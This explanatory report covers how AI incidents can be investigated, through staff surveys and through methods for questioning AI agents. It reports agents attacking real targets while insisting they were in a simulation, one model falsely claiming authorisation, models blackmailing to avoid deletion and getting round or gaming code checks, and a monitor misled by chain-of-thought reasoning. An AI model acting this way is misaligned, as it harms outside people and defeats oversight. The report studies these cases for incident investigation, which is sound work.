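METR questioned more people for its study of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and used informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

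METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. That estimate and the employees' figure could both be right, because they measure different things. But the employees' figure is partly guesswork, because they had to imagine doing their current work without AI. The polls mainly show that an outside organisation can get answers from staff at an AI company, at least when it asks about productivity and nobody expects to be blamed.

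### How OpenAI explained a release it regretted

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company began withdrawing the update within days, and on May 2 it published a long explanation of what had gone wrong.

OpenAI wrote that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured flattery, so the company had to choose between good test results and the testers' impressions. It went with the results and later called this the wrong decision.

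This comes closer to explaining a decision than AISI's sentence about its earlier judgment, because it includes the evidence on each side and which side prevailed. But it doesn't include who made the choice, how many testers had doubts, whether any of them argued for a delay, or what the decision-makers thought would happen if the testers were right.

Readers can't tell from OpenAI's explanation whether the managers had weighed the testers' doubts before the release. Someone may have found the doubts in the files afterwards, and the company may then have described the decision as a choice between two kinds of evidence. The testers' written comments could show what warnings existed. An investigator who wanted to know what the managers thought of those warnings would need notes from the time, or would have to question the managers separately and compare their answers.

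### What the reporting rules ask for

Governments have begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, which could in principle include the reasons for decisions. The table shows what should be reported under the main rules and frameworks.

| Rule or framework | Who reports, and when | What the report covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, normally within 15 days | The incident; the provider must also investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action |
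| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that have signed its safety chapter, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, within 15 days | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model |
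| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, within 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| OECD common reporting framework | Voluntary; a model for national systems | 29 criteria on the incident, the harm, the AI system and its setting |

None of these texts calls for information about who approved the system or what that person believed. The Code of Practice comes closest because it calls for a root cause analysis, but that analysis covers the model's outputs and what contributed to them, including safeguard failures. A company could respond that nobody had been monitoring a test, without explaining why people had thought monitoring was unnecessary.

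There is a reasonable case for leaving such a question out, because these reports go to authorities, some of which can impose penalties. If a form asked for the manager's reasons, the company's lawyers would probably write the answer. The deadlines could still be useful, because a company that has to report within 72 hours or 15 days must talk to its staff while their memories are fairly fresh.

### Who controls an outside inquiry

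Critics of the OpenAI inquiry argue that it was not really independent. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, agreed the list of questions and could redact any information that was not already public. It could also decide whether to invite them back. Some critics want the law to guarantee investigators the kind of access the US government's air accident investigators have.

METR concedes part of this. It took no payment from OpenAI, though it did use free access to OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. While writing its report, it knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledges that this affected some of its judgment calls but stands by its conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of risks at several AI companies, METR similarly admits that it sometimes left out unflattering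 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

This dependence is probably a bigger problem for questions about people than for questions about agents. Employees have little to lose from a description of how an agent reasoned, but a report on who approved a restart, and why, could embarrass the managers who decide whether METR may return.

Companies mainly defend the limits as a way to protect secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information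 and publish their conclusions.

The public then has to take much of the evidence on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research could show other developers how to do the same and so make the risks worse.

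Competition is a strong reason to keep training methods secret, but it applies to few of the answers a decision-maker would give after an incident. An engineer who says she thought the internet connection was closed reveals nothing useful to a competitor. A manager who says he restarted a test because a new model was due in three weeks might reveal something useful, but an investigator could report that he felt under time pressure and leave out the date.

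Anthropic relaxed its terms in October 2026. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public without revealing what they cover. The day before Anthropic announced these terms, METR proposed that AI developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private.

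Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal if lawyers lead the response to an incident, as they often do after computer break-ins. If Anthropic's lawyers were the first to ask employees why they had made a decision, METR might be unable to read the answers. It would then have to question the same people itself, after they had rehearsed their reasons with a lawyer.

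## Can an AI agent be asked why it acted?

In the hacking incidents of 2026, staff decided how to run the tests, but AI agents chose what to attack. Investigators have since questioned some of those agents, in one case more than 2,000 times. Many of the agents' answers contradict one another. No published account describes staff being questioned as thoroughly as the agents were.

The remedy depends on the agent's reasons, as it did with the refund manager. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make a program run faster, a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape monitoring, it would find a way round the filter. The essay lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to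 have a more innocent explanation, so the action alone is poor evidence of intent.

AISI had this problem in August. Its researchers were not yet sure when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it had believed the situation was a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

### Stopping the record to ask a question

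For its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic took the transcript of an incident, cut it off at a chosen point and inserted a question from a person. The model then answered as it might have if someone had interrupted the test at that moment. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the researchers collected many answers and counted them.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and real systems outside the test installed it. The model had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation.

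The agent's answers depended on how the researchers asked. It often replied differently to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible real harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but the increase suggests that the expected reader influenced the answer.

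Further questions sometimes led Mythos 5 to retract an earlier answer. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then dismissed that figure as a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

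An older model, Opus 4.7, changed its answers in the opposite direction. It had attacked a real company's system, and in 75% of answers it claimed to have authorisation. When the researchers asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. An investigator who asked only the first question would have concluded that the model thought it had permission.

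Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of what a model believes. But the model may have had no settled belief to report, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

The answers also changed over the run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged possible effects on real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and when the model published the software it was close to zero. It jumped to about 40% after the system summarized the transcript for the second time. An answer from one point in a run therefore doesn't reliably show what the model would have answered at another.

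### The same evidence, one piece at a time

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs that it was on the real internet. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as evidence of a real system. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

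Part of this gap is reasonable. The test's instructions said the model had no internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation, and the copies saw each result without that context. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, while the running model had to raise the question itself. But the instructions don't justify explaining away hundreds of contrary signs, and the model never systematically tested whether the instructions were wrong.

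### Why Anthropic revised its July account

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. It thought Claude had attacked real targets because Claude believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

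One reason for the change was experiments in which researchers edited the transcript and reran the model from the edit. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the internet was fake, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. When researchers added such evidence just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45%.

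A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the software by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the July account was partly right. What the model took to be real somewhat influenced its actions, but only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The same kind of test gave more support to Opus 4.7's explanation that it had permission. The model acted against the real company's system in about 69% of unedited reruns, and in 67% when the researchers added proof that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore probably affected its actions, even though it abandoned that belief as soon as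 anyone questioned it.

Reruns also showed that Mythos 5 was influenced by something it had not mentioned: how recently the researchers had reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continues largely because it has already been doing so. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect of position on shoppers in a similar way.

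The other new check was to read the model's activations, its internal numbers as it processes text. One tool turns these into short written descriptions. In its reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated. For 44 of those actions (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. This might mean that the model had some doubt that its reasoning didn't show. But the descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

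Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Caution about the newer methods is fair, since small changes in how researchers set up a rerun or an activation tool can alter the result, but researchers' familiarity with the older methods doesn't make those methods accurate. Anthropic had relied on the chain of thought in July, and most of the evidence that the model's stated belief explained little came from the reruns.

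A related test shows how persuasive written reasons can be. An automated monitor that read Mythos 5's chain of thought along with its actions flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human investigators might avoid being swayed in the same way by judging an agent's actions before they read its reasons.

### What AISI found in October

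In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the July incident at AISI. They started from a summary of the run, like those a model works from when its transcript grows too long, and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person the model was targeting was real and had nothing to do with the test. They then either asked the model about that person or let it continue, with another model simulating the outside world so nobody could be harmed.

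With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued or prepared to in 3 of 25 runs.

In the main comparison, six of the seven models showed a gap between their answers and their actions when asked whether a real person would be harmed. Three showed a clear gap when asked only whether the person was real. The number of models counted as having "known better" therefore depends partly on the question.

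Järviniemi and colleagues also found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers. In one, Mythos 5 reasoned that a responsible test designer would never direct it to attack a stranger, so this person could not be a stranger. That assumes the attack was part of the test, which is what the model needed to show. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the person was simulated, which the researchers take as a sign of motivated reasoning. However, the person was real, and the researchers could more easily have overlooked weak arguments for that true conclusion.

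Their evidence about timing is stronger. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the person was simulated. The researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs. The reviewing model judged that the new evidence suggested the person was real in 18 of the runs and supported Mythos 5's conclusion in only one.

These results agree well with Anthropic's, though the two organisations shared findings as they worked. Järviniemi and colleagues also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the models' own reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how to verify either.

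### Does the written reasoning explain the action?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer or action. Anthropic cites tests of Mythos 5 and work by Betley and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a model's chain of thought doesn't always include all of its reasoning.

A model may also write down a reason that has little effect on what it does. In one well-known test, models blackmail people who are about to delete them, and some of their written reasoning is about their own survival. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Macar and colleagues found these sentences had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed someone. Hopman and colleagues found a much larger effect from a line in the instructions that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that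 line, one Claude model's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

The essay also describes a case in which tests supported one of a model's stated reasons but not the other. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to submit a small change to some code, but an automatic check blocked the change because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got round the check instead of fixing the errors. It sometimes wrote that fixing them would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model cheated less often, which is consistent with the first reason. When they asked it what someone else should do in the same position, it never advised leaving the errors alone, so the second reason was probably a rationalisation.

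Asking can also change what an agent does. In another experiment, the same model often cheated by copying known answers into its solution. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing so. Questioning an agent during its work may therefore alter the behaviour that investigators want to explain. They can keep the record of the original run intact by questioning a copy instead.

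### How an agent's answers compare with a person's

| What investigators need | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| An account from before the outcome | Rarely possible; she usually knows what happened | Possible if they stop the transcript early enough |
| Several independent answers | Each answer may affect the next | Each copy answers without seeing the others' replies |
| Neutral wording | Wording affects the answer | Wording affects the answer |
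| Candour | Fear of blame or legal advice may keep her silent | The model answers, but differently when it expects privacy |
| A test of whether the reason mattered | Comparison of many decisions | Edited reruns of the same decision |

Reruns avoid hindsight bias, one of the worst problems with human testimony, because the copy is stopped before the outcome. Investigators can also put other models in exactly the same position. Kumari reports that three other models, restarted from the same point in AISI's incident as Mythos 5, began the attack in only 0–13% of reruns.

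But a copy can read the transcript and may infer a plausible reason from the text, as an outsider would, or even do worse than an outsider. When Anthropic asked whether the reasoning in Mythos 5's transcript had been biased, Mythos 5 agreed in only about 23% of answers, while two newer models given the same transcript nearly always agreed. However, the newer models may just be more likely to accept criticism, especially of actions they did not choose.

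To rerun an agent, investigators also need the full message history and copies of the files it was using. If the agent dealt with live websites, they have to simulate the sites' replies, and the model may notice that the replies are simulated.

Mythos 5's answers resemble human rationalisation, but that doesn't show the same process produced them. A manager who admits more in private than in public is usually protecting herself, whereas a model might give different answers in private because of patterns in its training text. Nobody has shown which explanation is right. The essay on warning shots notes that one part of a model could drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. It suggests treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Investigators can test for such a factor without deciding what, if anything, the model believed.

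### A cause the agent could not have reported

Part of the explanation was a choice people made before the incident. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Staff were unsure how good the tasks were, and weak evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic trained one version of the model with these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them, which employees found much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation.

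Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such tasks showed less biased reasoning than the released model. Mythos 5 could not have reported any of this, however skilfully anyone questioned it. Anthropic's account gives the considerations on both sides, but an investigator would have to ask the staff who made the choice and whether anyone argued for the other version.

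## How could a survey be run after an AI incident?

Investigators can rerun an AI agent months after an incident, but in that time staff forget, read the official account and change jobs. Anyone who wants to survey them therefore has to prepare before an incident, as Shiller did before the 1987 crash.

Suppose an AI company is testing how well a new agent can break into computers. The agent should attack only a simulated network, but the test machines still have internet access, and it breaks into a real firm's server. Forty people had a part in leaving the connection open. The company's records show who signed what, but not why nobody closed the connection, so the company asks an outside team to survey all forty.

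### Whom to ask

The team draws up its list from approval tickets, meeting invitations and message channels before it hears anyone's explanation:

- 6 researchers who designed the test and wrote the agent's instructions
- 9 engineers who built and maintained the test machines
- 5 security staff who reviewed the test or should have
- 7 people who ran the test and watched the results
- 4 managers who approved it or set its deadline
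- 3 executives who set the policy on internet access
- 4 contractors who supplied the simulated network
- 2 former employees who worked on the set-up and have since left

Some of these people did nothing, such as a security reviewer who never opened the ticket. They belong on the list because a missed review may explain more about the incident than the approval does. If a respondent names someone the team overlooked, the team sends that person the form too and recalculates its figures with the larger total.

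### From the first day to the sixth month

| When | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Copies messages, tickets, meeting notes and any recorded forecasts. Asks all forty people to write down what they did and when, before they read a timeline or compare stories |
| Days 2–7 | Sends the ten questions below, to answer in working hours |
| Weeks 2–3 | Compares the answers with the records, phones people who haven't replied, and interviews about ten people whose choices mattered most |
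| Week 4 | Gives the combined results to the official reviewers and the staff |
| Month 6 | Asks the main questions again, and asks what the official report left out |

The second round, in the sixth month, is useful for finding out whose account has changed. It is a poor way to collect new facts because people will remember less by then. Suppose a security reviewer wrote in the first week that she had trusted the ticket, but now says her manager told her not to hold up the test. She may feel freer to speak, or she may have picked up a colleague's version. A message from before the incident could show which account is accurate. Without one, the team should report both answers.

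### Ten questions

| Question | Could messages, tickets or meeting notes check the answer? |
|---|---|
| 1. What did you do about the test's internet access, and when? Start from the first time it came up. | Mostly |
| 2. Before the test began, did you think the agent could reach the internet? What made you think so? | Partly; they show what you had been sent, but not what you took in |
| 3. What did you expect the agent to do during the test? | Only if you wrote down a forecast or told someone |
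| 4. What else did you consider doing, if anything? | Partly, through drafts and meeting notes |
| 5. Did you have doubts about the internet access that you didn't raise? What were they? | Rarely; a private message might mention them |
| 6. Who did you think was responsible for deciding whether to close the connection? | They show who was responsible, but not who you thought it was |
| 7. Had anyone asked to delay an earlier test? What happened? | Mostly |
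| 8. How much did each of these affect what you did: the deadline, earlier tests that went well, a belief that someone else had checked, the wish for a realistic test, something else? | Not directly; dates and past tests can make an answer more or less likely |
| 9. What have you read about the incident since, and have you discussed it with colleagues or a lawyer? | Partly |
| 10. Who else had a part in this, and what should we have asked? | Mostly, for the names |

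The list of causes comes late in the survey because a list suggests answers, as happened when Shiller asked investors about a trend line. The form should show the causes in a different order to each person, and it shouldn't let anyone edit earlier answers after seeing the list.

The answers about unvoiced doubts are among the most valuable and the hardest to check. Meeting notes would record no objection from an engineer whether the engineer kept quiet about a doubt or had none.

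### Twenty-six answers from forty people

Suppose 26 of the 40 people surveyed reply, and 13 of them, or half, say they had doubts they didn't raise. If none of the 14 who didn't reply had such doubts, the share among all 40 is 13/40, or 32.5%. If all 14 did, it is 27/40, or 67.5%. Assuming the 26 answered truthfully, the true share is somewhere in this range.

The team asked everyone who had a part in the decision and isn't trying to estimate anyone else's views, so its results don't need the margin of error that pollsters normally add to allow for chance in who gets sampled. But the team doesn't know what the 14 people who didn't respond would have said, and they may have stayed silent because of what their answer would have been.

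The usual polling formula would give 50% plus or minus 19 points, which happens to be close to the range above. The two differ more as more people reply. With 39 answers out of 40, the formula would still give about plus or minus 16 points, although the true share would have to fall within a range only 2.5 points wide.

Following up with people who didn't reply therefore helps more than any statistical adjustment. If the team phones all 14 and 8 answer, 5 of whom had doubts, the possible share of people with doubts narrows to between 45% (18/40) and 60% (24/40).

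It also matters who is missing. If the 14 missing people include all four managers and all three executives, the team has learned nothing about the doubts of those who could most easily have stopped the test. The 13 doubts are only self-reports, so if four of the 13 people had mentioned theirs in a message before the weekend, the team should report four doubts with support and nine without.

### Forecasts made before the decision

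Before each test, the company could have asked everyone who approved it to spend two minutes writing down the chance that the agent would act outside the simulated network, whether the internet connection was closed, and how they knew. This would have made their later answers about what they expected much easier to check.

Suppose the security reviewer estimated the risk at 3% before the test, but a week after the incident she remembers her estimate as 15%. If the team had only her memory to go on, she would seem to have seen a serious risk and let the test go ahead. The team can see from the written record that she had expected very little trouble and that her memory has shifted.

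One incident can't show that 3% was a bad forecast, because unlikely things happen. But if staff forecast a 3% chance of failure before each of 200 tests, about six tests should fail. If 25 failed, the staff were badly overconfident. Some people will write a high number to protect themselves, which would also be noticeable if staff kept writing 30% and hardly any tests failed.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also provides a baseline for a wider group. It reports a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, which invited 350 national security practitioners and experts. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, 111 answered, 16 of them in interviews. Most respondents (87%) worked or had worked for the US government. OpenAI published its account of the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, so the answers show what respondents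 thought before they could have read it.

Several questions from the survey in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) would be worth repeating word for word. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, said in the report that the summer's incidents would surely have influenced the results, and that the findings could serve as a baseline. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended entirely on implementation and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

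Anyone who repeats the survey should start from the full report rather than the publicity. The press release says that 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records Tkeshelashvili saying at the launch event that respondents were very confident the scenario would happen, which a median of 33% doesn't support.

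The institute found its respondents through professional networks and referrals, so they don't represent all practitioners. That matters less if the institute surveys the same people again and compares each person's answers, as Vanguard could with its investors. The institute would still have trouble attributing a change in answers to the Hugging Face incident, because several other incidents became public in July and August. The survey can't replace a company's own forecasts, since its questions were about AI in general and not about whether a particular test was safe.

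### How accurately do AI staff report on their own work?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that compared what programmers believed about their work with what happened. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks they did with AI took 19% longer.

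The programmers could say roughly how long each task had taken, and the researchers used those reports for the completion times. But the programmers misjudged how long the tasks would have taken otherwise, which they had never seen. An engineer who rates how much the deadline affected her has the same difficulty, because she has to imagine the same week without one. Her answers about what she did and what she read deserve more trust.

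The slowdown result is out of date, since the tools date from early 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the real speed-up was probably larger because of nonresponse, which can affect even a trial that measures times. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason.

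METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR (2026) examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

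Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees when it judged that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, framing and coarse questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain in informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort.

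METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about productivity gains instead of the workers themselves. That is sensible for measuring output, since a manager may know better than an engineer how much the engineer produces. It would be a mistake after an incident, because the engineer knows better than her manager whether she thought the connection was closed.

### Lawyers, witnesses and contracts

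The company's lawyers will probably be the first to object, with good reason. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. A document in which 13 employees admit to doubts they never voiced would help anyone who sued the company. Running the survey through the lawyers might keep it out of court, but the findings could then be left out of any report, as often happens after computer break-ins.

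The team can reduce the legal risk by asking only what people did and believed, not who was at fault or whether anyone broke the law. Much of what people would reveal is also in messages and tickets that a court could demand anyway. But doubts they never voiced would be recorded only in their answers, and the form has to warn them that a court might order the team to hand those answers over. Some people will then leave their doubts out. Only a law like the ones that protect some hospital reviews would remove that problem.

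Official investigators may worry that a survey lets witnesses rehearse their testimony, or produces a second account that a defence lawyer can use to challenge the first. The team can show investigators the questions in advance and let them interview the managers and executives first, provided they do it within the week. It should never tell a respondent what someone else has said. If prosecutors are considering charges against someone, the team should not survey that person and should count them as a missing response. This makes the results less precise, but damaging a criminal case would be worse.

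Coaching is harder to prevent. A company can agree on an explanation in an afternoon, and many employees may be repeating it by the next morning, which is a good reason to collect written accounts on the first day. The team can also use the answers to question 9 to compare people who have read the company's explanation with people who haven't. If several people use the same unusual phrase, the team should treat it as coming from one source.

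Employment contracts may stop people from answering. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain have contracts that bar them from criticising the company for life. In late 2026 Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the post-employment restriction for new hires, but it left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, but a survey answer such as "I assumed someone else had checked" may not count as one. A protected disclosure is information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show a crime, a danger to health or safety, or a similar failure.

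The United States does not yet have a law on this subject. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Making such a report is rather different from explaining one's own mistake in a questionnaire, as an engineer might do after an incident.

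Staff have a recent reason to be cautious about answering a survey from an outside team. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had broken its procedures. It has not identified the information or the organisation, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but employees who receive a survey will probably think of the dismissals anyway.

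The company should sign a waiver before the survey starts. In it, the company would name the survey team, allow all forty people to share confidential information with the team, set aside any ban on criticism, and promise not to punish anyone for an answer. Anthropic's agreement with METR already covers sharing confidential information. If a company refuses to sign, the team should say so when it publishes its response rate.

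The survey also puts a strain on people who may already be blaming themselves. Some hospital staff in Adelaide lost sleep before their interviews. Even without that pressure, many technical workers in METR's survey complained of fatigue, and the national security survey took 30 to 50 minutes. A survey of ten questions is easier on people, particularly if they can skip any question and talk to a counsellor who doesn't report to their manager. With the respondent's consent, the team could also pass her first-day account to the official investigators so she doesn't have to repeat the whole story.

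### Who could hold the answers

The company itself is a poor choice to run the survey, because respondents would be confessing to their employer. A regulator that can impose fines has a similar problem, which is why NASA, not the FAA, receives pilots' reports. METR has interviewed staff at AI companies, but depends on those companies to invite it back. A university team would depend on them less, though it would need access to the company's messages and tickets to check respondents' answers.

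Whoever holds the survey answers should sign a contract with the company before any incident, when neither side knows whom the results will embarrass. The contract should let the holder publish without the company's approval, except for narrow redactions to protect secrets, and state what it had to leave out. For example, METR's November assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

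The answers have to be confidential rather than anonymous, because the team needs to match them with records and with answers from the second round. One person could keep the list that links names to answers, while the analysts see only code numbers. The contract should set a date for destroying that list soon after the second round, because the list can't be destroyed once a court or prosecutor has ordered the team to preserve its records.

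The company would receive only combined results, with no figures for groups of fewer than five. It would therefore get no separate figures for the four managers, three executives, four contractors or two former employees. The managers and executives had the most power to close the connection, so whoever runs the official review should ask them for their reasons on the record.
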